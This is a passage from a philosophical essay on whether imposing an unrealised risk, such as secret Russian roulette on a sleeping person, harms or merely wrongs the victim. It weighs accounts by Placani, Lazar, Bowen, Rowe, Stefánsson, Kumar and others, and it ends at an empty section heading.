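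Placani raises a related objection to Oberdiek's bullet example. What matters to the victim of an attempted murder is that somebody tried to kill her, though she may well say that one move to the left would have killed her. Placani agrees that risks can wrong people by restricting their autonomy, but she thinks the restriction is incidental in cases like this one.

### Victims who have no autonomy to lose

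Suppose the shooter does the same thing to a baby, or to someone in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease. Most people would think it at least as bad. Yet neither victim can lead an autonomous life at the time, so neither can lose autonomy by losing options. Placani gives the similar example of a person in a coma. The sleeper is different because she is an adult who still has the capacity to run her own life and will use it again in the morning.

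The baby will also have that capacity one day, and someone who killed her would deprive her of an autonomous life. But Bowen points out that if she survives, the shooter has taken none of her future. He concludes that it is implausible that the same round harms an adult but not a baby. Even if it were true, he argues, autonomy could not be what generally makes such risks matter, because the round played on the baby matters too.

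A defender could accept the first result and say that the loss of autonomy is one of several reasons not to impose risks. The round on the baby would then be wrong for some other reason, perhaps that it might kill her. But that reason applies to the adult too, so we have little need to appeal to the loss of options unless the round on the adult was considerably worse, and few people think it was.

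### Is it enough to believe that one is safe?

Even a baby, who cannot choose, can be safe or unsafe. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that people have an interest in security, which he defines as the robust avoidance of wrongful harm. He builds on the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on goods that depend partly on what would happen if things were different. For example, a man who would drop you if you lost your money is not your friend, even if you stay rich all your life. Similarly, Lazar thinks that to be secure you must not only avoid wrongful harm but also be protected from it in the relevant situations where you are less lucky.

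Lazar's main aim is to show that a killing is worse the more likely it was to kill an innocent person, but he also mentions a victim who survives when someone spins the cylinder of a six-shooter and pulls the trigger. He says the shooter surely wrongs the victim more gravely with three bullets in the gun than with one. Security could explain why, since each extra bullet makes survival depend more on luck.

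The appeal to security fits the sleeper much better than the appeal to lost options did. She can lack security without choosing anything. She can also lack it even though the chamber was empty, because security depends partly on what would have happened if the cylinder had stopped elsewhere. Lazar still has to show that a brief, unnoticed lack of security is bad for her. One of his reasons is that people who depend on luck have less control over their lives and so less autonomy. Bowen replies that this argument has the same problems as the autonomy view. It is also unclear how much control the sleeper had to lose, since anyone who is asleep depends on other people, and on things like safe wiring, to get through the night.

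Lazar's other reason is that security often rests on other people's goodwill, and that people are better off for having that goodwill even if they never need it. Bowen doubts that the goodwill of others improves a person's life unless she has a valuable relationship with them. The counterfactual account raises a further difficulty, because a shooter willing to risk the sleeper's life lacked goodwill towards her before entering the room, and would still have lacked it after staying away that night. Lazar limits a victim's complaint to the readiness to take risks that the act itself expresses, and leaves out any deeper recklessness. That is a sensible way to judge an act, but it does not show that the act caused the loss of goodwill.

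The philosopher Stephen John gives a different reason for valuing security in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being* (2011), which asks whether being at risk of not meeting one's future physical needs makes one worse off now. Herington (2019) sets out John's argument in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*. People have an interest in being able to make reasonable plans, and for John a plan is reasonable only if the beliefs behind it are likely to be true. Nearly every plan assumes that the planner will stay alive and functioning, so someone whose life is in grave danger cannot plan reasonably, even if she feels perfectly safe. To plan reasonably, John holds, she would have to be justified in relying on her survival, whatever she consciously believes.

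Herington disagrees, and explains why with an example of three women. At thirty, Ava learns that she has a heart defect with a 30 per cent chance of killing her each year. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and tells her that she is well. Carol is well and knows it. All three make the same choices, have the same successes and failures, and die in a car accident at forty. Ava's life plausibly went worse because she was afraid. The dispute is about Bao, who was in real danger but didn't know it. Herington concludes that her life went as well as Carol's.

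He considers three ways in which planning might be good in itself. It may help people understand their own actions, it may turn what they get into something they have achieved, and it may join the stages of their lives into a whole that they govern themselves. None of these requires the planner's assumptions to be well founded. Bao could do all three for ten years because she believed she would live. Herington adds Dina, who has a healthy heart and plenty of evidence of it but believes she has the defect. On John's view she can plan reasonably, yet she makes plans as short and timid as Ava's. Believing oneself safe therefore seems to be enough for planning, and Bowen agrees.

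The sleeper is an even harder case for John than Bao. Bao's plans rested on a false assumption for ten years, while the sleeper's plans for the next day rested on a doubtful assumption for only a few moments. She was making no plans during those moments, and she later carried out the ones she had. John's view also doesn't apply to babies, who do not make plans.

Daemen (2022), in *Being Sure and Living Well*, takes a position between the two. She thinks people are fully secure only if they are bound to keep the good in question, believe that they will, and have no fear about it. She explains "bound to" by what an observer who knew all the present facts would predict, and Herington defines factual security as the chance of keeping a good given the present state of the world. On both definitions, as with Stefánsson's ideal reasoner, the danger was over once the cylinder had stopped, so the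 trigger pull did not reduce the sleeper's security.

Lazar can avoid this result because he also counts situations in which the present is different, such as one where the cylinder stopped a notch further round. Herington calls this robustness and distinguishes it from security. He accepts that some goods require robustness, but only in certain respects. To be loved, for instance, a person needs care that would survive changes in the other's attitude to her, but it need not survive every possible accident. In Pettit's scheme, respect similarly requires that others reliably hold back from interfering with a person. The shooter did not hold back at all, so respect may be what the sleeper lost that night.

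### Dignity

Placani argues that people have an interest in dignity, which others set back when they treat them as less than equal. She counts it among Feinberg's welfare interests, because people need fair treatment as moral equals to pursue almost any plan of life. In one of her examples, a woman takes aim at her mother from a distance, meaning to kill her, but a passing car blocks the shot. The mother is not injured, but Placani thinks she is worse off for having been a target.

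Perry objects that a risk can set back only interests derived from more basic ones, such as the interest in not being injured. Bowen makes a similar point about derivative desires. Placani answers that Perry himself lists dignity as a basic interest. Her account also covers a person in a coma, whose worth as a human being does not depend on being able to choose.

It is less clear that the account covers the shooter. Placani limits her argument to people who intentionally raise the chance of a harm, without consent, in order to cause it. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A shooter who plays for the thrill may be closer to Martin than to the daughter. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks can also violate dignity but does not say which ones do. She could easily include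 gambling with someone's life for fun.

Bowen's main objection is that the view gets the explanation backwards. He thinks exposing people to risk is disrespectful because we owe it to them not to do so. If he is right, the disrespect cannot also explain why we owe it to them.

An answer may lie in Lazar's argument that a risky act reveals how much the agent values the person at risk. Someone who accepts a 0.8 chance of killing a person for a profit is treating that person's life as worth at most 1.25 times the profit (1 divided by 0.8). The shooter accepts a one-in-six chance of killing the sleeper for a moment's amusement. That makes sense only if the amusement is worth at least a sixth of her life, so the shooter is treating her life as worth at most six times the amusement. This describes the disrespect without mentioning any duty about risk, and it assumes only that her life is worth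 vastly more than that.

Disrespect may well help to explain why the act was wrong, but that explanation does not depend on the claim that the sleeper was harmed. Placani first argues that the act is wrong because of what the agent intends. She then argues that it can also be harmful, since people have an interest in not being wronged in this way, and she adds that nobody can violate another's dignity without acting wrongfully. The harm she describes therefore presupposes the wrong and cannot explain it. Bowen notes that disrespect, unlike ordinary harm, depends on whether the act was justified, so on the dignity view a justified risk would do no risk harm, while an unjustified risk of the same size would.

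### A tree instead of a revolver

Suppose the danger comes not from a shooter but from a rotten tree beside the house, and that nobody is at fault. One night, a gale gives the tree a one-in-six chance of falling on the sleeper's bed. It stays up that night and later falls harmlessly the other way, and she never learns of the danger.

If the revolver deprived the sleeper of a safe place to sleep, so did the tree. The tree also removed whatever factual security the revolver would have, and John's argument about plans applies equally to both. Herington uses natural dangers like the heart defect because examples with a human culprit mix judgements about well-being with judgements about wrongdoing. The tree case has no culprit, and few people would say that the sleeper's life went worse that night. But it would have gone worse if losing a safe option or a moment's factual security were a serious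 harm.

The tree could not insult the sleeper's dignity, and it would not deprive her of security in Lazar's sense, since he defines security by *wrongful* harm. Bowen counts this against both views. Harm in general does not require an agent, so he finds it strange that a risk should be harmful only when a person imposes it. His objection is not decisive, because some misfortunes do require another person, as the deceived wife's betrayal did. But if the sleeper's misfortune is of that kind, it lies in how the shooter treated her, and the one-in-six chance of death harmed her only because somebody chose to impose it.

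## Two electrocutions, a blank cartridge and a lottery machine: objections to counting risk as harm

Even if danger does set back some interest, whatever its cause, defenders of the harm account must still explain what happens to the risk harm when the outcome harm also occurs. The sleeper case hides this problem because the gun doesn't fire. Bowen illustrates it with two electrocutions. His argument applies to every version of the harm account because he assumes nothing about why risk is harmful.

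Suppose someone exposes two people, Hal and Quinn, to a risk of the same electric shock. Hal's chance of getting it is a half, and Quinn's is a quarter. If being at risk is harmful, a greater risk of the same shock is presumably more harmful, so if neither gets the shock, Hal has suffered more harm than Quinn. Bowen finds that plausible enough, given the assumption that risk is harmful. Now suppose both get the shock. They suffer the same outcome harm, but Hal has also suffered the greater risk harm, so he must be worse off overall.

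Bowen counts the shock as 100 units of harm and measures each risk harm crudely, by multiplying 100 by the probability of the shock. Hal's risk harm is then 50 and Quinn's is 25, so after the shock Hal's total is 150 and Quinn's is 125, even though the shock was the same and seems to have harmed them equally. Roulette gives similar results. If death counts as 100, a gunman who kills with six loaded chambers harms his victim by 200, while one who kills with a single bullet after a spin harms his victim by about 117, although both victims die.

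The argument relies on an intuition that defenders of the harm account share. Finkelstein and Placani accept that the totals should be equal, and Placani remarks that "a broken limb is a broken limb after all". Bowen adds that people usually expect compensation to match harm, so on their account Hal would be entitled to more money than Quinn for an identical injury. The result looks even stranger when nobody is to blame. If lightning struck two walkers, the account would imply that one came off worse because the lightning had been more likely to hit him.

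A defender might say that when people call the two harms equal, they are thinking only of the shock, not of the risk. Bowen replies by asking whether Hal was harmed more *all things considered*, and the answer still seems to be no. By contrast, if Hal had spent an hour dreading the shock and Quinn had not, everyone would agree that Hal had the worse day. This supports Bowen, because it shows that people add an earlier harm to a later one when they think there were two harms, and they don't seem to do this with an unnoticed risk.

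One can accept these objections and still say that Hal suffered the graver wrong. Bowen explicitly allows this, and it fits Lazar's view that playing Russian roulette with three bullets wrongs the victim more than playing with one. The objections apply only to theories that explain the greater wrong by a greater harm.

### Does the shock absorb the risk?

Finkelstein answers that the risk harm "is absorbed into the loss in welfare" if the harm risked occurs. Hal and Quinn suffer different risk harms as long as no shock comes, but once it does, each has suffered a total harm of 100.

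Placani adopts this idea and compares the risk harm to a seed and the outcome harm to the plant that grows from it. Someone who counts the plant does not count the seed again. She wants to avoid both double counting and an infinite regress. The risk of a limb breaking may rise through infinitely many values before it breaks, and if each of them were a separate harm, a person who broke a limb would also suffer infinitely many other harms.

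The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd had objected that it is circular to call the risk of a wrong a wrong, and Placani takes the same objection to apply to harm. She replies that the harm of being put at risk is distinct from the harm risked. But if the two are distinct, one would expect to add them up, whereas Placani has to say that the later harm includes the earlier one. Her seed analogy illustrates how that might happen, but it does not explain why it should happen with harms.

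Bowen has a more precise objection, which comes from comparing how each person fares with and without the shock.

| | Hal (chance of a half) | Quinn (chance of a quarter) |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm if there is no shock | 50 | 25 |
| Total harm if there is a shock and the harms add up | 150 | 125 |
| Total harm if there is a shock and it absorbs the risk harm | 100 | 100 |
| Difference the shock makes, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

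With absorption, the totals are equal, but the shock leaves Hal only 50 worse off than if he had escaped it, and Quinn 75 worse off. On the counterfactual account, these differences are the outcome harms, so the same shock does less harm to the person who was more likely to get it. That is no easier to believe than the unequal totals.

The oddity would also affect what people ought to do. Suppose a rescuer arrives after the danger has begun and can disconnect only one of the two before the current flows. If she saves Hal, he suffers a harm of 50 and Quinn a harm of 100. If she saves Quinn, Hal suffers 100 and Quinn 25. She would do less harm overall by saving Quinn, just because Quinn had been in less danger. Adding the harm of the risk to the harm of death avoids this, since the total is 175 whichever of them she saves, but it brings back the unequal totals when both die, 150 for Hal and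 125 for Quinn.

A defender could say that the shock does 100 units of harm to each of them, although part of that harm had already been done. Bowen compares this to a familiar puzzle about causation. Ann shoots Beth, but if Ann hadn't, Anna would have. Ann surely harms Beth, although Beth is no worse off than she would otherwise have been. Perhaps the shock similarly causes a loss that the risk would otherwise have caused by itself. Bowen notes that it is unclear how the counterfactual account should deal with such cases. Even if the account can handle them, a defender still has to explain why the risk harm disappears when the current flows, although it would have lasted otherwise.

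People may dislike being at risk only because they dislike being hurt, which would explain why the risk adds nothing to their complaint once they have been hurt. But if so, frustrating their desire to avoid risk does no harm when they escape injury either, for the reason Bowen gave in discussing desires. If people dislike risk for its own sake, being put at risk can still harm them, but then it is hard to see why an electric shock should cancel that harm.

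To avoid counting the insult twice, Placani could say that each victim suffers a single insult to their dignity, which isn't repeated when the current flows. But Bowen points out that the insult is presumably greater when the risk is greater, and the same whether or not the harm follows. Hal and Quinn then suffer the same shock, but Hal suffers a larger insult, so their totals are unequal again.

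Some ordinary losses behave as Finkelstein's solution requires. Suppose surveyors discover that a slope above two houses may give way, and the price of one house falls by half and the other by a quarter. Then the slope collapses and destroys both. The landslide costs the first owner the remaining half of the house's original value and the second owner the remaining three-quarters, but each has lost one whole house in total. Nobody finds this puzzling, so absorption is not incoherent. But the prices fell because buyers feared a landslide, and they would recover if engineers found that the slope was sound. An owner who never meant to sell in the meantime would then have lost nothing. If risk harm worked like this, the sleeper's harm would have vanished when the gun failed to fire.

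A simpler answer is that risk harms are small. Bowen's figures are only illustrative. If the risk harms were 2 and 1 instead of 50 and 25, the totals would be 102 and 101, and nobody's intuitions are precise enough to rule that out. This seems the best reply available, but it gives up most of the harm account's appeal. The account was supposed to explain why the sleeper has such a stringent right that nobody play roulette on her, and a harm too slight to notice beside an electric shock cannot explain that.

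### The blank cartridge

Rowe's "interference objection" is that a risk cannot, by itself, interfere with anyone's interests, and so cannot set them back. He argues this separately for evidence-relative risk and objective risk.

The example for evidence-relative risk involves Beth and Adam, the man on the park bench. Beth wants to kill Adam. She puts one cartridge in a six-shooter, aims at him and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes the cartridge is live, but it is a blank. The gun does not fire, and Adam notices nothing. Given Beth's evidence, the chance of killing him is one in six. In fact there is no such chance, because the blank would not have hurt Adam even if the gun had fired. Rowe concludes that the risk exists only in Beth's mind, and that her belief cannot set back Adam's interests.

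Rowe's target is Oberdiek, who judges risks by the evidence of a reasonable person and holds that they take away safe options. Oberdiek's defenders can reply that he never meant this loss to be physical, so the risk can harm Adam without physically affecting him. Rowe answers that a trap makes a path defective, while Beth's mistake leaves the bench as safe as before. If Adam saw the gun, he would no doubt stop thinking of the bench as a good place to sit. But any harm would then come from his fear or from having to move, and the risk would no longer be pure.

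The claim that something in one person's mind cannot harm another is too strong as a general principle. Stefánsson points out in a footnote that Adam may have a legitimate interest in Beth's loving him, even though her love exists only in her mind. Evidence-relative risk is also not quite a belief. If Beth were too drunk to think about the odds, the chance would still be one in six given a reasonable person's evidence.

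Even so, it is odd for Adam's welfare to depend on this kind of risk. Suppose a friend had told Beth about the blank, and she had pulled the trigger as a private joke. The cartridge, the gun and the bench are the same, but now there is no evidence-relative risk. If Adam is better off in this version, that must be because of what Beth had reason to believe when she took aim. Her evidence might well matter to him, much as her love might, since it bears on whether she was willing to kill him. But then her attitude harms him, and the chance of his death matters only as a sign of that attitude.

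The sleeper's position differs from Adam's because the shooter's gun held a live round that could have stopped under the hammer. Beth also wants her victim dead, whereas the shooter may only want a thrill. For a closer comparison, suppose the shooter plays the same game for fun, but the single cartridge in the gun is a blank that the manufacturer accidentally packed in a box of live ammunition. It is hard to believe that this makes the shooter's conduct acceptable. Most people would probably say that the sleeper could still complain, though perhaps with less confidence.

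### Ball number 13

In Rowe's other example, the risk exists outside anyone's mind. Beth builds a lottery machine holding 20 balls and connects it to a loaded gun pointed at Adam, who again suspects nothing. If the machine draws ball number 13, the gun fires. Beth switches the machine on, and it draws a different ball.

Rowe asks when the risk started to harm Adam, if it did. It can't have been when Beth finished building the machine, because nothing could happen until she switched it on. It can't have been when the ball came out either, because the draw settles whether the gun fires, so by then there is an outcome and no longer a risk. Rowe says the same is true of a revolver with one live bullet if someone spins the cylinder before pulling the trigger, as happens in the sleeper case.

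That leaves the moment when Beth pressed the start button. Here Rowe imagines a perfect predictor who knows all the earlier causes and can work out that ball 13 will not come up. The predictor only watches, so the prediction doesn't affect the machine. Suppose a guardian who looks after Adam's interests knows of the prediction. Rowe thinks she would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, since the gun is no more dangerous to Adam than an empty one. But if the risk itself were harmful, a rational guardian would pay something to remove it.

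One strength of this test is that it does not assume that only felt harms matter. A guardian of the deceived wife's interests, certain that she would never find out about the affair, might still pay a good deal to give her a faithful husband. The guardian would have no such reason to pay to remove a danger that she knew would never materialize. She might want to spare Adam the indignity of having a madwoman point a gun at him, but that reason to stop Beth would apply equally if the gun were empty.

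The question about timing is weaker on its own. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about when death harms the person who dies, and few conclude that it is harmless. A harm may be real even if nobody can say when it occurs. Rowe's argument therefore depends mainly on the guardian.

One might object that real guardians cannot predict lottery machines, and that the risk is harmful because we don't know the result. Rowe replies that the risk would then depend once more on what people know, which brings back the problem of the blank cartridge.

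### Stefánsson's reply

Stefánsson concedes that in a deterministic world, Rowe's objections work well against risks understood as relative frequencies. He thinks they fail against his own kind of objective risk, which he defines, following the philosopher Richard Bradley, as the judgement of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible. The ideal reasoner need not exist. The facts alone determine what such a reasoner would judge, so they fix the risk just as they fix the temperature. A high temperature can make it unsafe for someone to go running even if she has not looked at a thermometer, and Stefánsson thinks an unnoticed risk can set back her interests in the same way.

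He says that Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, provided that this gives ball 13 a probability above zero. He replies to the case of the perfect predictor that if someone can predict with certainty that the ball will not come up, the best possible judgement is that it will not, so its objective probability is zero. Adam was then never at objective risk, and the example cannot show that objective risks are harmless. If nobody could make such a prediction, Adam may well have been at risk, and Rowe has given no reason to think that a guardian would refuse to pay.

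The reply shows that Rowe has not proved objective risk harmless. It also explains why Rowe and Stefánsson reach different results. If risk is a frequency, the risk from the machine is still one in twenty after the prediction, but an informed guardian has no reason to worry about it. On Stefánsson's definition, a risk would give the guardian reason to worry, but a perfect prediction means that there is no risk.

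His view gives less support to the claim that the shooter harmed the sleeper by pulling the trigger. As explained in the discussion of informed desires, it implies that the sleeper was at no objective risk once the cylinder had stopped at an empty chamber, though she may have been at risk during the spin.

A defender could accept this and say that the shooter harmed her by spinning the cylinder, but that would be strange. Suppose the shooter spins the cylinder in the kitchen, intending to play, and then carries the gun upstairs. Aiming at her head and pulling the trigger would add nothing to the risk harm she had already suffered during the spin. Or suppose that the cylinder stops at the empty chamber, and the shooter has a change of heart on the stairs and goes home. If the ideal reasoner could not have foreseen the change of heart, the sleeper was at as much risk during the spin as if the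 shooter had gone through with it, and so suffered exactly as much risk harm. Yet most people would think that a shooter who went through with it did something far worse to her.

It also would not help to assume that the ideal reasoner does not know where the bullet is. If we assume this because the shooter had not looked, the risk becomes relative to the shooter's evidence, which is the kind of risk Stefánsson's definition was meant to replace.

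### Determinism

The stopped cylinder is one case of a more general problem. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, argue that neither the harm account nor Oberdiek's appeal to autonomy can explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world. In such a world, the state of things at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. The result of the spin is therefore fixed long before the shooter is born, and someone who knew enough could have predicted the empty chamber. If objective risk is the probability of harm given that knowledge, the harm in a pure risk always has an objective probability of zero, because by definition it does not occur.

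Nobody thinks that Russian roulette would become acceptable if physicists established that the world is deterministic. People who already believe in determinism don't regard the shooter as harmless, and they still condemn drunk driving. So if the wrong depended on an objective chance that determinism rules out, ordinary moral judgement would depend on a scientific question that seems irrelevant to it.

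Defenders of the harm account have a partial reply. Rowe himself assumes, as do the authors he criticises, that objective chances can exist in a deterministic world. Frequencies certainly can, since fair coins land heads about half the time whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic. Stefánsson also says that his account holds in either case. Determinism means that the facts fix the result, but it doesn't follow that any reasoner could know enough of the facts to predict it. If knowledge has limits, an ideal reasoner might still be unsure about a tumbling lottery ball. This reply is reasonable for the lottery machine but fails for the trigger pull, because someone could know that a particular chamber is empty without superhuman powers of prediction.

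Another way to keep the idea that the sleeper was at risk is to say that she could easily have died, since the cylinder only had to stop one notch further round. Even in a deterministic world, we can ask what would have happened if things had been slightly different, and Bowen thinks this closeness to death matters morally. But he denies that it is part of a person's wellbeing, partly because counting it as a harm would bring back the problem of Hal and Quinn. If both had received the shock, Hal's total harm would again be higher than Quinn's because he had been less safe.

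The same trouble arises if we take the outcome to reveal what the risk really was. Someone might argue that, since both victims of the two electrocutions got the shock, the probability was actually 1 for each of them, so their risk harms were equal. Bowen answers that, by the same reasoning, if the harm does not occur, the probability was actually 0 and there was no risk harm. This would save the harm account from the case of Hal and Quinn, but we would have to give up the claim that the risk harmed the sleeper.

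### What the judgement does not depend on

Maheshwari reports that most people would agree it is sometimes wrong to impose an evidence-relative risk even when the objective risk is zero. She quotes Parr and Slavny, who say that riskers do wrong "when they cast the dice, not just when they turn up snake eyes". Rowe holds that Beth wrongs Adam by pointing what she believes is a loaded revolver at him, whether or not he is in any objective danger. If these judgements are right, a harm that exists only where there is objective risk cannot explain them.

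Placani's remarks about dignity fit this pattern, though she draws a different conclusion. She says that a victim's dignity suffers even if someone somehow knows that the bullet will miss, but also that the victim must really have been exposed to a risk. These claims are hard to reconcile on Stefánsson's definition, since a known miss leaves no objective risk. The shooter in her example has still made the victim a target, but a person can also do that with a blank.

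A defender of objective risk harm can still say that the sleeper suffered two misfortunes, the wrong that she shares with a victim of the blank cartridge and an additional risk harm that only a live round can cause. We can test this by asking whether a live round makes the shooter's treatment of her much worse than a blank does when the chamber is empty and the shooter's evidence is the same. If it does, some objective danger matters, but if the two seem about equally bad, the additional harm adds little to the wrong. This comparison is better than asking about an obviously empty gun, because it changes the danger without changing what the shooter had reason to believe.

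Rowe draws a further conclusion that does not follow. He says that risky acts are less wrong than they would be if risks were harms, and that the moral objection to them is therefore weaker. The objection would be weaker if people had been counting a risk harm against the shooter and now had to stop. But if they would condemn a round with an unnoticed blank just as strongly, they were never counting it, and the objection is as strong as it was. Parr and Slavny don't appeal to risk harm in their explanation, which is that whatever makes an act wrong also makes it wrong to risk that act.

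Rowe's last point is that even if philosophers found an interest that objective risk sets back, the discovery would give people little guidance, because they can rarely tell how much objective risk they are imposing. The shooter could not see that the chamber was empty and had good reason to think there was a one-in-six chance of killing the victim. That was a decisive reason not to pull the trigger, and it would have been just as decisive if the cartridge had been a blank.

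## The unnoticed trespasser: being wronged without being harmed

If the trigger pull did the sleeper no harm, she has a complaint about it only if one person can wrong another without harming them. The best-known evidence that this is possible is a case from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are at work, a man lets himself into your house without damaging anything and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves the room as he found it. You never find out. Nearly everyone thinks he wronged you, yet it is hard to name any harm he did you. Ripstein's explanation is that you have the authority to decide who uses your home and for what, and the man made that decision himself.

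The opposing view is that the man did harm you. People have an interest in controlling what happens to their bodies and homes, and he set that interest back whether or not you noticed, which is a harm on Feinberg's definition. Some writers explain the roulette case in a similar way. Maheshwari attributes to Aaron James the view that the shooter sets back the sleeper's interest in controlling her exposure to risk.

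But suppose the neighbour's cat climbs through the window and sleeps on your bed for an hour, also without leaving a trace. You had no more control over the cat than over the man, yet nobody would say your life went worse that afternoon. A defender can plausibly answer that the interest is in controlling what other *people* do with your things. But the obvious reason for treating people differently from cats is that people have a duty to ask first. The interest then depends on the right, so a setback to the interest cannot explain why the man violated the right.

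A desire theorist has a better reply, since many people want strangers kept out of their beds for its own sake. The man thwarted that desire, much as the unfaithful husband thwarted his wife's. But he would also have wronged an owner who didn't care either way and had never given him permission. So it seems that people can wrong one another without doing harm. The shooter could therefore have wronged the sleeper even though she came to no harm, but this doesn't yet show that the shooter did.

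### A gun that touches nothing

The napping man entered your house and lay on your bed. The shooter also entered the sleeper's room, but that can hardly be the main complaint. Few people would think it much better if the shooter had aimed through her open window from a flat across the street, touching neither her body nor anything she owned. A theory that explains wrongs as boundary crossings is hard to apply to that version, because nothing left the gun.

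The shooter may have wronged the sleeper partly by using what was not his to use, as the napping man did. He staked her life without asking her, and the game would have been no fun with a pillow as the target. But a shooter who pulled the trigger for private amusement after checking that all six chambers were empty would also have used her, and most people would think that far less serious. Nor does this explain the wrong done by the drunk driver in Rowe's example, who had no use for the pedestrian. Both the shooter and the driver put someone in danger, and we still need to explain why that wrongs a person who comes to no harm.

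### What a sleeping person may expect

Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, describes an ordinary near miss. You are teaching your child to ride a bicycle when a driver speeds past, too fast for either of you to take in what is happening. Nobody gets hurt, but Kumar thinks the driver wronged you both. On his contractualist account, which follows Scanlon, the driver wronged you by ignoring your standing as people to whom he owed a justification. Whether the driver also harmed you may affect what he owes you afterwards, but not whether he wronged you.

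Kumar decides what people can justify to one another by comparing general principles instead of judging acts one at a time. One such principle would permit anyone to play one secret round of Russian roulette on a sleeping person. Kumar tests it from what he calls standpoints, meaning the reasons that people in a certain position typically have. People who are asleep have an extremely strong reason to want not to be shot, which he discounts by the likelihood that they will be. People who enjoy danger have a reason to want the thrill. Even discounted to one-sixth, the sleepers' reason is much stronger. Sleepers can therefore reasonably reject the principle, and everyone may legitimately expect others not to act on it. The shooter violates that expectation by pulling the trigger, whether or not the gun fires.

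Kumar takes risk to be relative to evidence, so the empty chamber makes no difference. He imagines a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child, who turns out to carry none of the dangerous mutations. Kumar holds that they put the child at risk, given what they knew, and were lucky. By the same reasoning, the shooter put the sleeper at risk even if the cartridge was a blank.

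This gives the sleeper a complaint of her own, because she was one of the people entitled to the expectation and the shooter owed it to her to act accordingly. It also explains how she might feel if she learned the truth. She would be relieved that she survived, but she could still resent the shooter for failing to do what was owed to her.

Kumar mainly applies the theory to a harder case from Parfit. A community buries nuclear waste to live somewhat better for a century. The policy also affects who meets whom and has children, so the people alive centuries later would not have existed without it. Even if the waste leaks and kills them at forty, their lives are worth living, so on the counterfactual account the policy did not harm them. Kumar thinks the community wrongs these people, even if the waste never leaks. Readers who find this hard to believe may suspect that his theory counts too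 many acts as wrongs.

The same suspicion arises in a variant of the original case. Suppose the shooter sees a shape under the blankets, has every reason to think it is the sleeper, and plays the round on what is really a heap of pillows, while she is spending the night in another town. On the shooter's evidence, the risk to her was one in six, so Kumar seems committed to saying that the shooter wronged her. Perhaps the shooter did, as someone might wrong a friend by plotting against him and failing. But her complaint now rests entirely on how the shooter behaved. Kumar bases every such complaint on the wrongdoer's conduct, so his theory is closer to the agent-focused account than it first appears. It remains a wronging account because the shooter owed the required conduct *to her*.

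Kumar grounds the duty of justification in respect for people's capacity to assess reasons and run their lives by them, but a baby does not yet have this capacity. Contractualists usually answer that someone else can object on the baby's behalf. That is a sensible extension, though it suggests that the baby's life is what really matters and the justification is secondary.

### The ball on the cone

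A theory that starts from wellbeing handles babies more easily, but it has to explain how a right can protect the sleeper's wellbeing when the violation didn't affect it. Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, addresses this problem for the interest theory of rights, which holds that a person has a right only if, and because, her wellbeing is important enough to put someone else under a duty. He pairs the sleeper with an airline passenger whom an attendant refuses to let board out of dislike. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on it. The attendant accidentally saved the passenger's life, but Bowen thinks the refusal still violated her rights.

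Bowen's solution borrows an image that the philosopher Timothy Williamson used to discuss knowledge. One ball lies at the bottom of a hole, and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a breath of wind would have knocked the second one off, so only the first was safe. Bowen proposes that rights protect the safety of people's wellbeing, which demands more than that they end up unharmed. Under his *safety condition*, a person has a right against an act only if the act leaves her worse off, in at least one close possibility, than she would have been in a close possibility where the agent refrains. The difference must also be large enough to justify a duty.

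The condition involves three possibilities for the sleeper. In the actual one, the shooter plays and the gun does not fire. In the second, the shooter stays away. She fares equally well in both, so the ordinary comparison does not show that she was wronged. In the third, the shooter plays and the gun kills her. This is very close to what happened, since the shooter does the same thing and only the cylinder stops elsewhere. Bowen compares the third possibility with the second. The sleeper loses the rest of her life in the third and has a quiet night in the second, and that difference is easily large enough to put the shooter under a duty. So she had a right that the shooter not play, even on the night when the gun did not fire. For the airline passenger, Bowen varies the other side of the comparison, asking how the passenger would have fared if the attendant had let her board and the plane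 had landed safely.

The condition avoids some of the harm account's problems. Bowen describes the act as loading the gun, spinning the cylinder and pulling the trigger, so he can count possibilities in which the spin comes out differently, even though the gun could not have fired once the cylinder had stopped where it did. The comparison also suggests that the stringency of the sleeper's right can be measured by the death she could easily have suffered.

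On the other hand, a single close possibility is enough to meet the condition, so the condition alone cannot explain why three bullets are worse than one. It is also very easy to meet. Bowen gives the example of a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient with a burst aneurysm. The patient will certainly die without treatment, but if a small miracle stopped the bleeding, the operation would be a needless ordeal. To avoid giving the patient a right against being saved, Bowen excludes possibilities that break the laws of nature. He adds that the condition is only one of several requirements, and that it may also matter whether the agent would intend the harm, or would do it rather than allow it. These additions do not obviously help with a careful driver whose tyre could burst beside a cyclist. Explaining why the driver may set out but the shooter may not play requires comparing the reasons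 for driving with the reasons for roulette, as Kumar does.

The two theories disagree about a version of the case from Maheshwari in which the gun is a fake and the shooter doesn't know it. Kumar thinks this changes nothing. Bowen thinks it matters whether the shooter could easily have had a real gun. If not, there was no close possibility in which the victim died, so the shooter was at fault but didn't violate her right. Bowen ties rights to facts rather than evidence because he thinks new evidence should change what people know about others' rights, not the rights themselves. He also points out that if rights depended on evidence, a person would have no right against conduct that injured her in a way nobody could have foreseen.

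He is not entirely comfortable with this result. He asks how much he would pay to avoid a danger that he knew would never come about, and answers "little, if anything", much like the guardian in Rowe's lottery case. He is therefore tempted to say that close possibilities stop mattering once people know they will not happen. The sleeper would keep her right, because nobody in the bedroom knew the gun would not fire. But his theory was supposed to rest on the facts, and this change would make it depend partly on what people know.

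A reader could also fairly ask why a person should have a claim about things that merely could have happened. Bowen replies that whether someone violates a right should not depend on luck of this kind. If you ask two people each to keep a ball still, the one who puts it in a hole has taken more care than the one who balances it on a cone, even if neither ball falls. People owe each other that sort of care. On the interest theory, the shooter's carelessness also wrongs the sleeper in particular, because her wellbeing is the reason the shooter had to take care. Like Smith, Bowen adds that the sleeper would feel wronged if she found out, though someone who accepts the agent-focused account will want to explain the feeling away.

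### Passing the explanation on to the killing

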